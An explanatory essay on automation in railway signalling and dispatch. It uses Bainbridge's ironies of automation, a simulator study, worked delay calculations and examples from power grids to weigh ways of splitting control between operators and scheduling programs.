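In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest. They also ask the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But the more reliable the automation is, the less often the operator controls the system. The operator therefore loses practice and may not know what the system was doing just before the failure.

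In a simulator experiment by Balfe and colleagues, six signallers spent an average of 365 seconds of each 15-minute period sitting back and watching the screens when automatic route setting (ARS) was running, compared with 22 seconds under manual control. Workload rose steeply with ARS when a platform closed, and Balfe and colleagues think this was because the signallers had to become involved in the traffic again.

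The experiment can't show whether the signallers had lost track of the trains. The researchers didn't measure awareness, partly because no validated test existed for signalling. A half-hour session also can't show whether skill fades over several years with ARS. To test that, a railway could have signallers from centres with and without ARS manage the same disruption manually, after each had practised on the simulated area.

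Training partly addresses the problem Bainbridge raised, but it reduces the savings from automation. A railway that expects automation to pay for itself by requiring fewer skilled operators may have to spend more on training those who remain.

### Adding up the hours

An automated system can do better than operators most of the time and still cause more delay overall. Suppose a railway runs for 100 hours, 95 of them normal and 5 disrupted. Automation saves 2 minutes of delay in each normal hour and adds 50 minutes in each disrupted hour. It saves 95 × 2 = 190 minutes and adds 5 × 50 = 250, so total delay rises by 60 minutes.

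In general, if automation saves g minutes in a normal hour and loses l minutes in a disrupted one, it reduces total delay only when the share of disrupted hours is below

g/(g + l).

Here the break-even share of disrupted hours is 2/52, or 3.8%, so the same system would help a line with disruption in 3% of its hours but harm one with disruption in 5%.

This is also why a single reliability figure can mislead. Balfe and colleagues cite an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that automation less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. The system in the example outperforms operators in 95% of hours, far above that threshold, yet the railway would be better off without it.

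Giving the disrupted hours to operators could restore the gain, depending on how well they take over:

| Control of the 5 disrupted hours | Result in normal hours | Result in disrupted hours | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation stays in control | +190 | −250 | −60 minutes |
| Operators do as well as without automation | +190 | 0 | 190 minutes |
| Operators do 20 minutes worse per hour | +190 | −100 | 90 minutes |
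| Operators do 50 minutes worse per hour | +190 | −250 | −60 minutes |

Handing control to an operator is better than leaving the automation in control as long as the handover loses less than 50 minutes per disrupted hour. But it must lose less than 38 minutes per disrupted hour for the railway to do better than it would with no automation at all. An operator could lose that much by noticing the problem late, misjudging where the trains are, or being out of practice.

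The railway can also give operators practice by having them control a few normal hours. If they control 10 of the 95, the railway saves 20 fewer minutes. This is worthwhile if the practice improves their performance by more than 4 minutes in each disrupted hour. But routine traffic may be poor preparation for a closed station, so the same hours might be better spent in a simulator.

### Dividing authority

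Asking operators to approve every decision keeps them involved, but it takes time. If a busy hour brings 120 suggestions and each takes 20 seconds to check, the operator will spend 40 minutes checking them. The arrangement is more practical when there is no rush. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that in air traffic management, people who plan the distribution of flights up to seven days ahead have ample time to review a computer's recommendations.

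In October 2015, engineers were introducing the program by Lamorgese and colleagues on a network of 52 stations in eastern Latvia, used mainly for freight. Under the plan, the program would send its decisions about freight trains directly to the track, while dispatchers would approve its decisions about passenger trains and handle every conflict involving a passenger train.

Suppose four trains in five carry freight and conflicts arise between pairs of trains at random. Then 64% of conflicts (0.8 × 0.8) involve only freight trains, and the dispatcher has to check the other 36%. With 120 suggestions an hour, checking would take about 14 minutes of each hour instead of 40.

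The weakness of dividing control by type of train is that both types use the same track. The program might send a freight train onto a single-track section and leave the dispatcher with only poor choices for an express half an hour later. The type of train also indicates how much a bad decision might matter to passengers, but not how likely the program is to make one. During a track closure, for example, the program would still control the freight trains even if it handled closures badly.

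Dividing authority by situation avoids this if someone recognises the situation in time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and others for power grids, in which the program warns the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its own action. In the 100-hour example, suppose operators do 10 minutes worse in a disrupted hour than they would without automation. Handing control to the operator then saves 40 minutes if the hour turns out to be disrupted and loses 2 if it doesn't. The program should therefore hand over whenever the chance of disruption is above 2/42, or about 5%. At that threshold most warnings would be false, so operators might start to ignore them. A higher threshold would save less time in this calculation but could work better in practice.

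Another method, used by the GridOptions tool in a power grid control room, is to give the operator several options with the evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance, because the operator has to weigh the options instead of just accepting or rejecting one. Comparing them takes longer than approving a single suggestion, which could rule out the method at a junction where the next train is 90 seconds away.

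The operator and the program can also do different parts of the same job. A dispatcher could tell the program that a platform is closed and that the last connection of the night must wait, then let it work out the order and timing of the trains. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned the human and the program separate tasks in advance. Their average g was 0.22 compared with the better of the human or the program alone, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 review, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, though other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

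Auto-routes already divide signalling in this way, and they accounted for most of ARS's improvement over manual control in the six-signaller experiment. A railway could begin with auto-routes and let a program choose between trains only at junctions where replays show it does better than the signallers.
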